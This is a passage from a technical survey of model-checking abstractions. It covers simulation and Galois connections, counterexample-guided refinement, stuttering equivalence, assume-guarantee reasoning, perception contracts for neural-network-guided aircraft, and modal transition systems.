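This condition is stricter than bisimilarity. A counter that adds 1 at each step alternates between even and odd numbers, so it is bisimilar to a model with the two states "even" and "odd". But the condition x′ = x + 1 is true for x = 0 and x′ = 1 and false for x = 0 and x′ = 3, although 1 and 3 are both odd. Grouping numbers by parity is therefore not a congruence for this program.

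Designers of program analyses were already using similar approximations in abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. In this framework, two functions describe an abstraction. The function α maps sets of concrete states to sets of abstract states, and γ maps sets of abstract states to sets of concrete states. They form a Galois connection if α(X) ⊆ Y exactly when X ⊆ γ(Y).

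In 1995 Loiseaux, Graf, Sifakis and colleagues showed that abstraction by Galois connections coincides with simulation. Given a relation R, let α(X) contain the abstract states related to at least one state in X, and let γ(Y) contain the concrete states related only to states in Y. These two functions form a Galois connection. Let pre(X) be the set of states that can step into X. Apart from the conditions on labels and initial states, R is a simulation exactly when, for every set X of concrete states,

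α(pre(X)) ⊆ pre(α(X)).

This means that if an abstract state represents some concrete state that can step into the set X, it can step to an abstract state that represents a member of X. Verifiers can therefore use abstractions from program analysis in which groups of concrete states overlap, such as "charge at least 20" and "charge at most 50". A surjection h does not allow overlap, because it assigns each concrete state to a single group.

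### The experiments of 1994

Clarke and colleagues tested their method on several programs and circuits, including a 16-bit multiplier that works by repeated shifting and adding. The remainder of a product after division by m depends only on the remainders of the factors, so they replaced one factor and the output with their remainders. They kept the other factor exact because its bits control the additions. For m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, they verified that the output always has the right remainder unless the multiplier reports an overflow.

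No two of these five numbers share a factor greater than 1, and their product, 110,880, exceeds the 65,536 possible outputs. By the Chinese remainder theorem, an output with the right five remainders must be the right number. The checks took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time and were impractical without abstraction.

A multiplier that always reports an overflow would also pass these checks. To rule this out, they used a different abstraction, which keeps only the number of bits in each value. If the two factors have at most 16 bits in total, their product fits in 16 bits, and if they have at least 18, it does not. If they have 17, the product may or may not fit, and this abstraction cannot determine which. Since each abstract model simulates the same program, the program satisfies all the universal properties proved on any of the models.

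Another example was an array of eight cells that sorts numbers by comparing neighbours. Its abstraction records only whether each number is below a threshold c. The model checker treats c as an extra variable that never changes, so one check covers every threshold. Clarke and colleagues verified that, for every c, the numbers below c eventually come before all the others and stay there, which implies that the array ends up sorted. This is a liveness property, and it holds in the abstract model because the comparisons with c preserve enough of the sorting process to guarantee progress. The verification, including a check that the array neither loses nor adds numbers, took just under five minutes.

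They used symbolic values in the same way for the processor circuit with more than 10^1300 reachable states. The abstraction distinguishes three register addresses, ra, rb and rc, and treats all others alike, so the 64 registers reduce to three. The content of each register is one of two symbolic values, their sum, or "something else". For addition, they checked that if an instruction adds ra and rb and puts the result in rc, and the pipeline does not stall, then rc contains the correct sum three steps later. This property uses only AG and AX.

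Verifying the circuit took just under 6.5 hours. Earlier methods had handled such circuits only up to 8 registers of 32 bits, which took about 4.5 hours. Their running time grew with the cube of the number of registers, while the time with abstraction grew linearly.

### Refining a model that is too coarse

When an ACTL* property fails in the abstract model, the model checker produces a counterexample, which may be spurious. Finding out by hand, and then choosing a better abstraction, takes skill and time. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, automated the process in four steps:

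1. Build an initial model by merging states that the conditions in the program and the property cannot tell apart.
2. Check the property in the model. If it holds, it also holds in the concrete system, and the procedure stops.
3. If it fails, replay the counterexample on the concrete system. Start with the concrete initial states in the first group. At each step, find all their successors and keep those in the next group. If some states remain at the end, the counterexample is real, and the procedure reports it.
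4. If no states remain at some point, the counterexample is spurious. Split the group where the replay got stuck and return to step 2.

In one example from Clarke and colleagues, a variable takes the values 1 to 12, and the model merges these in threes. The abstract counterexample passes through all four groups. Replaying it on the real system reaches 1, 2 and 3, then 4, 5 and 6, then only 9, and then no values at all. The value 9 is a dead end because the system can reach it but cannot step from it to the fourth group. The model has a step from the third group to the fourth because of 7, which can step there but is unreachable. Clarke and colleagues call 7 a bad state, and they call 8 irrelevant because it is unreachable and cannot step to the fourth group. The refinement must put 7 and 9 in different groups, while 8 can go with either.

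With several variables, there may be many ways to separate the dead ends from the bad states. The method groups the values of each variable (or cluster of related variables) separately, so a split between two values of x applies for every value of y. In the following example, the group to be split contains nine states, and a dash marks an irrelevant state:

| | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
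| y = 7 | bad | – | – |
| y = 8 | dead end | – | bad |
| y = 9 | – | dead end | dead end |

Two columns can stay merged if no row has a bad state in one and a dead end in the other. Two rows can stay merged if no column does. If x = 3 and x = 4 stay together, all three rows must be separated, which gives six groups. If x = 4 and x = 5 stay together, y = 7 and y = 9 can too, which gives four groups.

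Finding the refinement with the fewest groups is NP-hard. To prove this, Clarke and colleagues encode a graph as a table with one row and one column for each vertex. Entries on the diagonal are bad states, entries for unconnected pairs are dead ends, and all others are irrelevant. Extra rows and columns prevent the rows from merging. A set of columns can then merge exactly when its vertices form a clique, meaning that they are all connected to each other. The smallest number of columns therefore gives the smallest number of cliques into which the graph can be divided, and finding that number is known to be NP-hard.

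When there are no irrelevant states, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best refinement. The tool therefore treats irrelevant states as bad, which always removes the counterexample but may create more groups than necessary.

In their tests, the checking time fell from 2,343 to 546 seconds for a model of a PCI bus, which connects parts of a computer, but hardly changed for some smaller designs. The hardest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements), which two leading model checkers of the time had failed to verify. After three refinements, the new tool found a previously unknown bug.

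Counterexamples to liveness properties usually end in a loop that repeats forever, so the replay needs a stopping point. Clarke and colleagues proved that m + 1 rounds of the loop are enough, where m is the number of concrete states in the smallest group in the loop. A concrete run that completes m + 1 rounds visits this group m + 1 times, so it must visit some state in the group twice, and the part in between can repeat forever.

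On the robot, the method removes the spurious run that stays in "high", but only by undoing the whole abstraction. The "high" group has 80 states. The replay goes from charge 100 down to 21 and then fails, because the next state is in "low". Charge 21 is the dead end, and charges 22 to 100 are the bad states, since each can step to another high state. Splitting off charge 21 leaves a group of 79 states that still has the same kind of loop, so the next refinement splits off charge 22, and so on. After 79 refinements, each high charge has its own group. "Eventually docked" now holds in the model, but the model has 82 reachable states, as many as the real robot.

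On a finite system, the procedure always ends, because each refinement splits a group and no group can be smaller than one state. Clarke and colleagues guarantee a correct answer for ACTL* properties whose counterexamples are single paths or loops. The guarantee does not cover the vending-machine property AG(paid → AX tea ∨ AX coffee), because a counterexample to it needs two runs that separate after payment. On an infinite system, refinement may never end. For example, the countdown program always reaches zero, but splitting off the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves an infinite group that can step to itself after every split.

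## Stuttering and logics without "next", from 1983

"Eventually docked" held in the robot's model only after refinement had restored all 82 states. The bisimulation quotient is no smaller, because whether a formula with X holds can depend on step counts. Leslie Lamport argued that specifications should not depend on the number of steps. His paper *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983) introduced invariance under stuttering, which requires that repeating a state in a run any finite number of times never changes whether the run meets the specification.

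The condition solved a late-1970s puzzle about how to prove that a detailed program correctly implements a coarser one. Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, gives the example of the statement x := x + 1. A specification may treat it as one step, while the processor carries out three: load, add and store. If x starts at 0, its values are 0, 1 in the specification and 0, 0, 0, 1 in the implementation. The implementation is correct, but the formula "x is 1 at the next step" is true at the start of the specification's run and false at the start of the implementation's.

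In a later note, *Stuttering Steps*, Lamport (2018) compares a run to the frames of a video. A faster camera records the same state on more frames, and the result is still a valid video of the same system. He also holds that a state assigns values to all variables, including those of other systems. A specification in which a clock's minute display changes at every step would therefore imply that no clock anywhere shows seconds.

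This argument applies to systems that have no common clock. Browne and colleagues warn that in a concurrent program, "next" refers to the next state of the whole system, which may result from a step of an unrelated process. A synchronous circuit has a common clock, and the 1994 check of the processor circuit needed the "next" operator X to express that a sum is correct three steps later.

### Runs that differ only in repetition

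Two runs are stuttering equivalent if one can cut each into finite, non-empty blocks so that all states in the first blocks of both runs have the same labels, and likewise for the second blocks, and so on. Merz (2026) gives short examples in *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance*. Repeating "abbccca" forever is equivalent to repeating "aaaabc" forever, since both reduce to a, b, c, a, b, c and so on. Repeating "abac" is not equivalent to repeating "aaaabcc", because only the first has an a between b and the next c.

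Lamport's clock example shows why the "next" operator X causes trouble. A clock with hours and minutes goes through 11:23, 11:24, 11:25. A clock that also has seconds may, if we ignore the seconds, go through 11:23, 11:23, 11:23, 11:24. The formula X "11:24" is true of the first run and false of the second, although the runs are stuttering equivalent.

Stuttering-equivalent runs satisfy the same LTL formulas without X. The proof is by induction on the formula, and only the "until" case is not immediate. Suppose the first run satisfies φ U ψ, with ψ true at some position in block k. The first run from that position is stuttering equivalent to the second run from the start of block k, so by the induction hypothesis ψ holds there too. Every earlier position of the second run lies in an earlier block, and φ holds throughout those blocks in the first run, so φ also holds at each of these positions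 in the second. The argument fails for X because one step may leave the block in one run and stay inside it in the other.

Some formulas with X are still invariant under stuttering. For example, F(docked ∧ X ¬docked), which means "the robot is docked at some point and then leaves", is equivalent to F(docked ∧ F ¬docked). Peled and Wilke (1997) proved in *Stutter-invariant temporal properties are expressible without the next-time operator* that every stutter-invariant LTL formula has an equivalent LTL formula without X.

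The reason is that a stutter-invariant formula only has to be right on runs without repetition, apart from a final label that may repeat forever. On these runs, "at the next state" means "after the next change of labels", which U can express by listing the possible labels before and after the change. This listing can make the formula much longer, and according to *A Note on a Question of Peled and Wilke Regarding Stutter-Invariant LTL* (2000), Peled and Wilke's translation can produce a formula exponentially larger than the original.

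### Stuttering and branching

For CTL* without X, equivalent runs are not enough. Suppose a vending machine goes from "ready" to a "paid" state in which coffee is available. From there it can serve coffee, or the coffee can run out, which leads to a second "paid" state that offers only tea. In another machine, the coffee may also have run out already when the customer pays, so "ready" can step directly to the second "paid" state. The two machines have the same runs up to stuttering. But only in the other machine can the customer go from "ready" straight to a state where coffee is out of reach:

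E(ready U (paid ∧ ¬E(paid U coffee)))

A stutter bisimulation is a relation R that separates such machines. For every pair (s, t) in R, it requires the following:

- s and t have the same labels.
- If s can step to s′, then t can reach some t′ with (s′, t′) in R in zero or more steps, and every state before t′ on the way is related to s.
- The same holds with s and t exchanged.

Zero steps are allowed, so t may stay where it is if s′ is still related to t. The condition on the intermediate states distinguishes the two vending machines. To match the direct step from "ready" to the tea-only state, the first machine would have to pass through the "paid" state with coffee, which is not related to "ready".

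In 1989, Rob van Glabbeek and Peter Weijland introduced branching bisimulation, the corresponding relation for systems with labels on the steps. Steps inside a component count as silent, and a system may take silent steps before it matches a visible one. Milner's older weak bisimulation also ignores silent steps but places no condition on the intermediate states, so it treats the two vending machines as equivalent. In *Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation*, De Nicola and Vaandrager showed how to translate between the two kinds of labels, so results and tools for one kind also work for the other.

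### Runs that stutter forever

The definition above ignores divergence, which is a state's ability to stutter forever. For example, one robot is "away" and must dock at its next step, while another is "away" and can either dock or stay "away". The second robot's step from "away" to itself needs no matching step, so the two are stutter bisimilar. Yet "eventually docked" is true of the first and false of the second, which may stay away forever. De Nicola and Vaandrager call a relation that ignores divergence "divergence-blind".

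Divergence-blind relations still preserve many properties. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik, in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*, studied the one-directional versions, in which the abstract model only has to match the concrete system. A finite run is enough to show that an existential property such as E(p U q) holds, and a divergence-blind simulation carries that run over to the model. EG p needs an infinite run, which a divergence-blind simulation can lose by matching all its steps with no steps. Since AG is the negation of an EU property and AF is the negation of an EG property, "never empty" carries over from the model to the system but "eventually docked" may not. To preserve both, the simulation must also match infinite stuttering.

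Browne and colleagues had avoided the gap in 1988 by comparing whole runs. Their definition requires every run from one state to have a matching run from the other, with both runs cut into finite blocks so that corresponding blocks contain equivalent states. A run that stays away forever consists of infinitely many such blocks, so the matching run must stay away forever too. They proved that two states of a finite system are equivalent exactly when they satisfy the same CTL* formulas without X, and that CTL without X is enough to distinguish any two inequivalent states. The proof is much harder than the one for ordinary bisimulation, because two inequivalent states can have the same finite behaviours up to stuttering and differ only in their infinite ones.

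De Nicola and Vaandrager related both kinds of equivalence to CTL* without X by interpreting its quantifiers, A and E, in two ways. If the quantifiers range only over runs that continue as long as possible, as is usual, the logic corresponds to the divergence-sensitive relation. If they also range over runs that break off earlier, it corresponds to the divergence-blind one. "Eventually docked" is then false of every robot that is not docked yet, because a run may break off before the robot docks. The formula therefore no longer distinguishes the robot that must dock from the one that may stay away.

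They also found a simple way to make the divergence-blind relation sensitive to divergence on finite systems. They add one new state with its own label, and a transition to it from every state that has no successor or lies on a cycle of states with equal labels. Two states of the original system are then divergence-sensitive equivalent exactly when they are divergence-blind equivalent in the extended system.

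### The robot in two states

Suppose the robot's only labels are "docked" and "empty". The reachable states then form two groups, the dock and the 81 away states. Partition refinement for stuttering uses a splitter B′ to divide a group B into the states that can reach B′ by moving only through B and those that cannot. Every away state can reach the dock through other away states, so neither group splits. Ordinary partition refinement would split off charge 20 immediately.

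The quotient therefore has two reachable states, "away" and "docked", and each steps to the other. "Away" would have a loop only if away states could stutter forever, but the charge falls at every step, so no away state lies on a cycle of away states. "Eventually docked" is true in the quotient and hence of the real robot. An existential abstraction with the same two groups would have the loop.

| System | Reachable states | AG ¬empty | AF docked | AX docked |
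|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot at charge 100 | 82 | true | true | false |
| Existential abstraction | 2 | true | false | false |
| Stutter quotient | 2 | true | true | true |

The last column shows the effect of leaving out the loop. The quotient docks in one step and the robot in 81, so an engineer who checked AX docked on the quotient would wrongly conclude that the robot docks in the next step. A universal property with X that held on the existential abstraction would also hold on the robot. The quotient does not simulate the robot, so only formulas without X are safe to check on it, but it strongly preserves these, including AG EF docked.

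Now suppose the robot can pause at charge 57 for any number of steps, possibly forever. A divergence-blind quotient still has two states and no loop, so "eventually docked" is wrongly true in it. The divergence-sensitive quotient has three states. Charges 57 to 100 form one that can stutter forever, and charges 20 to 56 form another that must dock. The first has a loop, so "eventually docked" is correctly false.

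Some infinite systems have a finite stutter quotient but no finite bisimulation quotient. One example is a countdown program that stays positive for finitely many steps from any positive number and then remains at zero. Two states, "positive" and "zero", describe it exactly up to stuttering. "Eventually zero" holds in this model because "positive" has no loop, but leaving out the loop requires knowing that every countdown ends. On a finite system, a search for cycles settles this. For the countdown program, the engineer still has to prove liveness with a ranking function, here the number itself.

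### Deadlock and components

Divergence-sensitive equivalence still treats a deadlocked system, which can do nothing, as equivalent to a livelocked one, which takes silent steps forever. The difference matters when either system runs alongside a process that can take a single visible step. With the deadlocked system, only the process can move, so every run that continues as long as possible includes its step, and "the visible step eventually happens" is true. That property is false with the livelocked system unless a fairness condition is imposed, because the silent steps can go on forever while the process never moves.

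Modelling a halted program as repeating its final state hides the difference between deadlock and livelock, so an engineer should add these repetitions only after combining the components. Alternatively, the engineer can use a finer relation, divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity. According to *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity* (2020), this is the coarsest equivalence that separates deadlock from livelock, preserves CTL* without X and still holds when systems run in parallel. *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* (2009) proves that two systems are equivalent in this sense exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of CTL* without X in parallel with every possible system.

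### A timed example

Bellegarde, Julliand and colleagues (2006) face both problems in systems with real-valued clocks in *Experiments in the use of τ-simulations for the components-verification of real-time systems*. They check a property on one component and want it to hold after the component joins its environment. The component alone is therefore the abstract model, and the environment's own actions count as silent.

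The first relation, a timed τ-simulation, has three conditions. The component must match every action it takes part in within the full system. If the full system lets an amount of time pass, the component must be able to let the same amount pass. When the environment acts alone, the component's state must not change. Parallel composition guarantees this relation, but the relation preserves only safety properties, because the environment might block the component or keep acting by itself so that the component never acts.

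The second relation excludes both by requiring that joining the environment creates no new deadlock and that no run has only silent actions from some point on while time advances without bound. Bellegarde and colleagues proved that this relation preserves every property in MITL, a version of LTL that attaches time intervals to its operators and has no X. These properties include liveness with a deadline, such as "an answer arrives within five seconds". The relation preserves deadlines because it matches the time that passes, even though it ignores the number of steps.

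They tested the method on a production cell with at least seven components and on a network protocol. In the production cell, checking one component and then the relation took less time than checking the properties on the full model. In both examples, the method also handled some cases that the direct check could not.

### Computing the quotient and avoiding the full system

The first algorithm for stuttering equivalence, by Browne and colleagues, takes time proportional to |S|⁵, where |S| is the number of states. For a million states, that is 10³⁰. They conjectured that a much faster algorithm existed. In 1990 Jan Friso Groote and Frits Vaandrager reduced the time to M · |S|, where M is the number of steps between states. Groote and Wijs (2016), in *An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation*, announced a bound of M · log |S|, the same as for ordinary bisimulation,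 and measured speedups of orders of magnitude on large systems.

Their algorithm did not quite meet this bound. *Stuttering equivalence is too slow!* (2016) gives inputs on which it takes longer, and confirms the bound by fixing the two problems that cause the delays. *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity* (2019) achieves the same bound directly for systems with labelled steps. It also recommends reducing a system to its quotient before other checks, since few equivalences that ignore silent steps are finer than branching bisimilarity, and the coarser ones are faster to compute on the reduced system.

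Like ordinary partition refinement, all these algorithms need a complete list of states and steps. Partial-order reduction, the main practical use of stuttering, avoids building that list. Suppose ten processes can each take one step, none affects another, and only one step changes a label used in the property. The ten steps can occur in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 states. In every order, the old labels hold for one or more states and then the new ones hold, so all the runs are stuttering equivalent, and a model checker can explore a single order, with 11 states.

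At each state, the checker may explore only some of the possible steps if it meets three conditions. First, no step that depends on the chosen steps may happen before one of them does. Second, if the checker skips any possible step, the chosen ones must not change any label in the property. Third, the checker must not postpone a step all the way around a cycle, because it could then miss that step's effects. Every run of the full system then has a stuttering-equivalent run in the reduced one, so both systems satisfy the same LTL formulas without X. Branching-time formulas need a further condition, for example that the checker explores either a single step or all of them at each state.

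Model checkers such as Spin use this reduction. The tool must first establish stutter invariance only for properties that contain X, and deciding this is PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas.

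## Verifying systems part by part, from 1985

Partial-order reduction skips many orders of steps, but the model checker still explores states of the whole system. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the whole system. An engineer proves that a component behaves correctly whenever its surroundings meet an assumption, then proves separately that the surroundings meet it. Pnueli proposed this in *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs*, presented in 1984 and published in 1985. He wrote ⟨φ⟩ M ⟨ψ⟩ for the claim that every system that contains M and satisfies φ also satisfies ψ.

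Suppose the delivery robot shares its dock with other robots. It can dock only while the dock is free, and it loses one unit of charge for each step it waits. If the software that assigns the dock has 10,000 states and the robot has 102, the two together have up to about a million. But the robot depends on only one fact about the software, for example that the dock is never busy for more than 10 steps in a row. A model of this assumption needs 11 states to count the busy steps so far. The engineer checks the robot together with this small model and finds that the charge never falls below 10. A separate check, without the robot, shows that the small model simulates the dock software, so the robot never runs empty at the real dock.

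### The basic rule

Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Modular Verification*, worked out the theory for universal properties, after a first version in 1991. Write M ≤ N if N simulates M, where the labels need to agree only on the basic facts that N uses. Write M ∥ N for the combined system. Its states are pairs of states that agree on all shared facts, and both parts step together. Besides the fact that ≤ is transitive, the theory needs three results:

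- M ∥ N ≤ M.
- If M ≤ N, then M ∥ K ≤ N ∥ K for every component K.
- M ≤ M ∥ M.

The result about adding K holds because, for any run of M ∥ K, N has a run that matches M's part. Pairing that run with K's part gives a run of N ∥ K.

Since M ∥ N ≤ M, every ACTL* property that holds for a component alone also holds in every system that contains it. The rest of the system can remove runs of the component but cannot add any, so existential properties may no longer hold.

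The basic rule has two premises. The component M must satisfy φ when combined with the assumption A, and A must simulate the real surroundings N. The conclusion is that N ∥ M satisfies φ, for any ACTL* formula φ:

1. N ≤ A, because A simulates the surroundings.
2. N ∥ M ≤ A ∥ M, because adding M to both sides keeps the simulation.
3. A ∥ M satisfies φ, so N ∥ M satisfies φ too, by the ACTL* theorem.

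Clarke, Long and McMillan had already suggested in 1989 that a simple "interface process" could replace a component's surroundings. If the engineer knows nothing about the surroundings, A can be a model that sets the component's inputs to any values at every step. Grumberg and Long proved that if a circuit satisfies an ACTL* formula when combined with this model, it satisfies the formula in all surroundings.

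### Formulas as components

Engineers often find it easier to write an assumption as a formula ψ than as a transition system. For every ACTL formula ψ, Grumberg and Long construct the largest model of ψ, called its tableau, which simulates a system N exactly when N satisfies ψ. The engineer can use the tableau as A in the basic rule, and then show that A simulates the surroundings by checking ψ on them.

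Each state of the tableau is a set containing the basic facts true in that state and formulas beginning with AX, which specify what must hold after the next step. A state can step to any state where what those formulas require is true, and the initial states are those where ψ is true. For AF docked, an initial state either is docked or contains AX AF docked. An undocked state containing AX AF docked can step to itself, which delays docking by a step. A fairness condition excludes the runs that delay it forever.

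AF docked has no finite largest model without a fairness condition. If a system with n states satisfies AF docked on all its runs, every run docks within n steps, because a longer wait would contain a loop that the system could repeat forever. Such a system cannot simulate a robot that takes n + 1 steps to dock.

With fairness conditions, matching single steps is no longer enough. A broken robot that stays away forever can match each of its steps with the tableau's loop, although it never docks. Fair simulation therefore compares whole runs. If (s, t) is in the relation, s and t must agree on the basic facts that t's system uses, and every fair run from s must have a matching fair run from t, with related states at every position. The broken robot fails this test because the only run that matches its own is unfair. The ACTL* theorem still holds if A means "on every fair run".

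Fair simulation is harder to check than ordinary simulation. Grumberg and Long gave polynomial-time methods for checking it when the larger system has no fairness conditions or is deterministic, and left the general case open.

They tested their approach on the controller of a simple processor. Its execution unit interprets instructions and asks the access unit to push data onto a stack, pop data off it or fetch the next instruction. They wanted to show that the processor always fetches another instruction, which is a liveness property. Each unit relies on the other, so the proof goes back and forth:

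1. Without any assumptions, the execution unit never requests two operations at once and never withdraws a push or pop request before it is complete.
2. Given this, the access unit and a small model of the memory complete every push and pop, and eventually either have an instruction ready or see a jump to another part of the program.
3. Given this, the execution unit always fetches another instruction.

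Let M be the execution unit, N the access unit with the memory, and A and B the assumptions that the steps pass on. The checks establish M ≤ A, A ∥ N ≤ B and that M ∥ B satisfies φ. Then

M ∥ N ≤ M ∥ M ∥ N ≤ M ∥ A ∥ N ≤ M ∥ B,

so M ∥ N satisfies φ. The proof uses the execution unit twice, which is why it needs M ≤ M ∥ M.

One safety check on the access unit failed at first because a push and a pop could arrive together. The designers had assumed this would not happen, and the model checker confirmed that the execution unit never sends both at once. To complete the proof for a real processor, someone would still have to show that the small memory model simulates the actual memory.

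### Abstracting each part separately

An engineer can also simplify each component and then combine only the simplified versions. Graf and Loiseaux (1993), in *Property Preserving Abstractions under Parallel Composition*, proved conditions under which the combined abstract components simulate the combined real ones. They covered components that step together, components that take turns, and mixtures of the two.

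When components take turns and share variables, the abstraction has to treat shared and private variables separately. Suppose two components share x, and the first also has a private variable y. The first component's abstraction keeps only whether x = y. When the second component changes x, x = y may become false. But the abstract model stores whether x = y as a private variable of the first component, so its value can't change during the second component's turn. The abstract model then lacks a step that the real system can take, so it is no longer an over-approximation.

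In their example, two motors move a vehicle across a rectangle, one horizontally and one vertically, while a controller sends it to three points in turn. The vehicle's position consists of two real numbers, so the system has infinitely many states. They reduce each coordinate to three values (at one edge, in between, or at the other edge) and abstract the motors and the controller one at a time. The combined model has five variables with three values each, so it has at most 243 states. This model is enough to check the order of the visits, provided the vehicle keeps moving from point to point.

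### Circular reasoning

The processor proof begins with a claim that needs no assumptions. In a circular proof, by contrast, each part's guarantee depends on the other's. For example, two devices hold one bit each, x and y. Both bits start at 0, and at every step, each device copies the bit the other held just before.

Let the guarantees be "x is always 0" and "y is always 0". If y is 0 up to step n, then x is 0 up to step n + 1, and the same is true with x and y exchanged. Both bits start at 0, so by induction on n they stay 0 forever. The circular proof is sound because a violation of a safety property must happen at some first moment, and neither device can be the first to fail.

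Now let the guarantees be "x is eventually 1" and "y is eventually 1". If y is ever 1, x is 1 one step later, and vice versa. Both bits stay 0 forever, but a circular rule would conclude that both eventually become 1, because each device meets its guarantee if the other does. Adding deadlines exposes the mistake. "x is 1 by step n + 1" follows from "y is 1 by step n", which follows from "x is 1 by step n − 1", and so on down to a claim about step 0, which is false.

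Even for safety, the circular argument needs a delay between the devices. If each device instead keeps its bit equal to the other's current bit, each still satisfies "always 0" whenever the other does, but both bits could be 1 from the start. The circuits in Grumberg and Long's theory have this delay, because their outputs depend only on the current state and an input can affect only the next state.

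### Finding assumptions automatically

In 2002 Dimitra Giannakopoulou, Corina Păsăreanu and Howard Barringer showed how to compute the weakest assumption for a component and a safety property. This assumption holds in exactly those surroundings where the component satisfies the property. For the robot, the assumption that the dock is "never busy for more than 10 steps" is stronger than necessary, since the dock can safely stay busy longer while the robot's charge is high.

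The weakest assumption can be large, and a simpler one may be enough. In 2003 Jamieson Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu used an algorithm that learns an assumption from counterexamples. The algorithm proposes an assumption, and a model checker tests both premises of the basic rule. If the component can violate the property under the assumption, the algorithm excludes the behaviour that led to the violation. If the surroundings violate the assumption, the checker replays their behaviour on the component. The replay either reveals a real error or shows that the behaviour is harmless, in which case the next assumption allows it. On finite systems the search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the weakest assumption.

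### Systems with neural perception

A neural network that interprets camera images is very hard to model, because its output depends on light, weather and millions of parameters. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed using assume-guarantee rules for systems that contain such networks, but did not settle how claims about the network should relate to the safety of the whole system.

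In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) solved this by deriving an assumption on the network's outputs without analysing the network. They studied an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

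Their model of the controller and the plane allows any estimates, however wrong. They marked each state from which the plane could reach an error before the network's next output, and then excluded every sequence of outputs that might lead to a marked state. With three ranges for the distance and three for the heading, the controller and plane have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges for the distance, the controller and plane have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

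Another version of the assumption also refers to the plane's true position and shows which mistakes are harmless. If the plane is right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network meet the assumption, so they use a monitor that checks the network's outputs while the plane is moving and aborts at the first output the assumption forbids. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so it uses the stricter version of the assumption, which refers only to estimates. The plane is then safe however badly the network performs, provided that the model of the controller and plane is accurate and that aborting is itself safe. The monitor does not guarantee that the plane makes progress. Using error rates measured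 on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 the longer the plane taxis, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

A perception contract is an assumption built using data from the network. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a map from each true state to a set of possible estimates. The network's estimate must always lie in this set, and the system must stay safe whichever estimate in the set the controller receives. These requirements are the two premises of the basic rule, with the contract as A.

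They applied this to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. Their algorithm discarded lighting conditions until it could prove that the contract keeps the aircraft on a safe approach. In some of the discarded conditions, sun glare hid the runway markings. Of ten simulated landings under discarded conditions, eight were unsafe.

The network's side of the contract was tested on a sample of about 40,000 estimates, and only 92.4% met it. In 30 further landings under the accepted conditions, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. All 30 landings were safe, but the basic rule does not prove this, because it requires every estimate to meet the contract.

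That system does not check the contract during a flight, because doing so would require knowing the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse, to compute the set of true states that could have produced the network's estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in that set. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where the original cruise control was unsafe, this method kept the car safe in 33 and lengthened the corrected drives by only 2.8% on average. They attribute the 12 failures to computed sets that did not contain the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, had used a similar method to land a real quadcopter that failed to land safely without it.

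Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a contract gives no measure of safety when the network breaks it. They replace the set of possible estimates with measured probabilities, using a separate table for each lighting condition. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but 53.87% of dark ones. If a plane has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead, its worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 steps is 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. A single table for all images gives 0.307, which hides the difference.

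They also apply assume-guarantee reasoning to successive stretches of time. Suppose that whenever the plane starts a stretch in a position that meets a certain condition, the probability of an error during the stretch is at most ε, and if no error occurs, its position at the end also meets the condition. Then the probability of an error within k stretches, in any order of light and dark, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.15, the bound is about 0.80 for ten stretches.

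## May and must transitions, from 1988

Assume-guarantee rules rely on simulation, so they apply only to universal properties. To prove existential properties, a model must also include steps that the concrete system can certainly take.

Larsen and Thomsen's *A modal process logic* (1988) introduced models with may transitions, which a system is allowed to take, and must transitions, which it must be able to take. They wanted specifications that could leave some choices open. *20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a measurement system. One specification requires the system to poll its sensor after each request and report the value, and another requires it to log every value it polls. If each specification lists exactly the steps the system has, no system meets both, because the first has no logging step and the second has no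 requests or reports. If the first also allows logging and the second also allows requests and reports, a system that polls, logs and reports meets both.

### Refinement and evaluation

In a modal transition system, every must step is also a may step. Larsen and Thomsen put labels on the steps. Models for abstraction usually have labels on the states, and a basic fact can be true, false or unknown in each state. A concrete system refines such a model if some relation R between concrete and abstract states meets four conditions:

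- For every concrete initial state s, there is an abstract initial state t with (s, t) in R.
- If (s, t) is in R, every fact that is true in t is true in s, and every fact that is false in t is false in s.
- If (s, t) is in R and s can step to s′, then t has a may step to some t′ with (s′, t′) in R.
- If (s, t) is in R and t has a must step to t′, then s can step to some s′ with (s′, t′) in R.

If there are no must steps, the fourth condition holds trivially and R is a simulation. If every may step is also a must step, the last two conditions are those of bisimulation.

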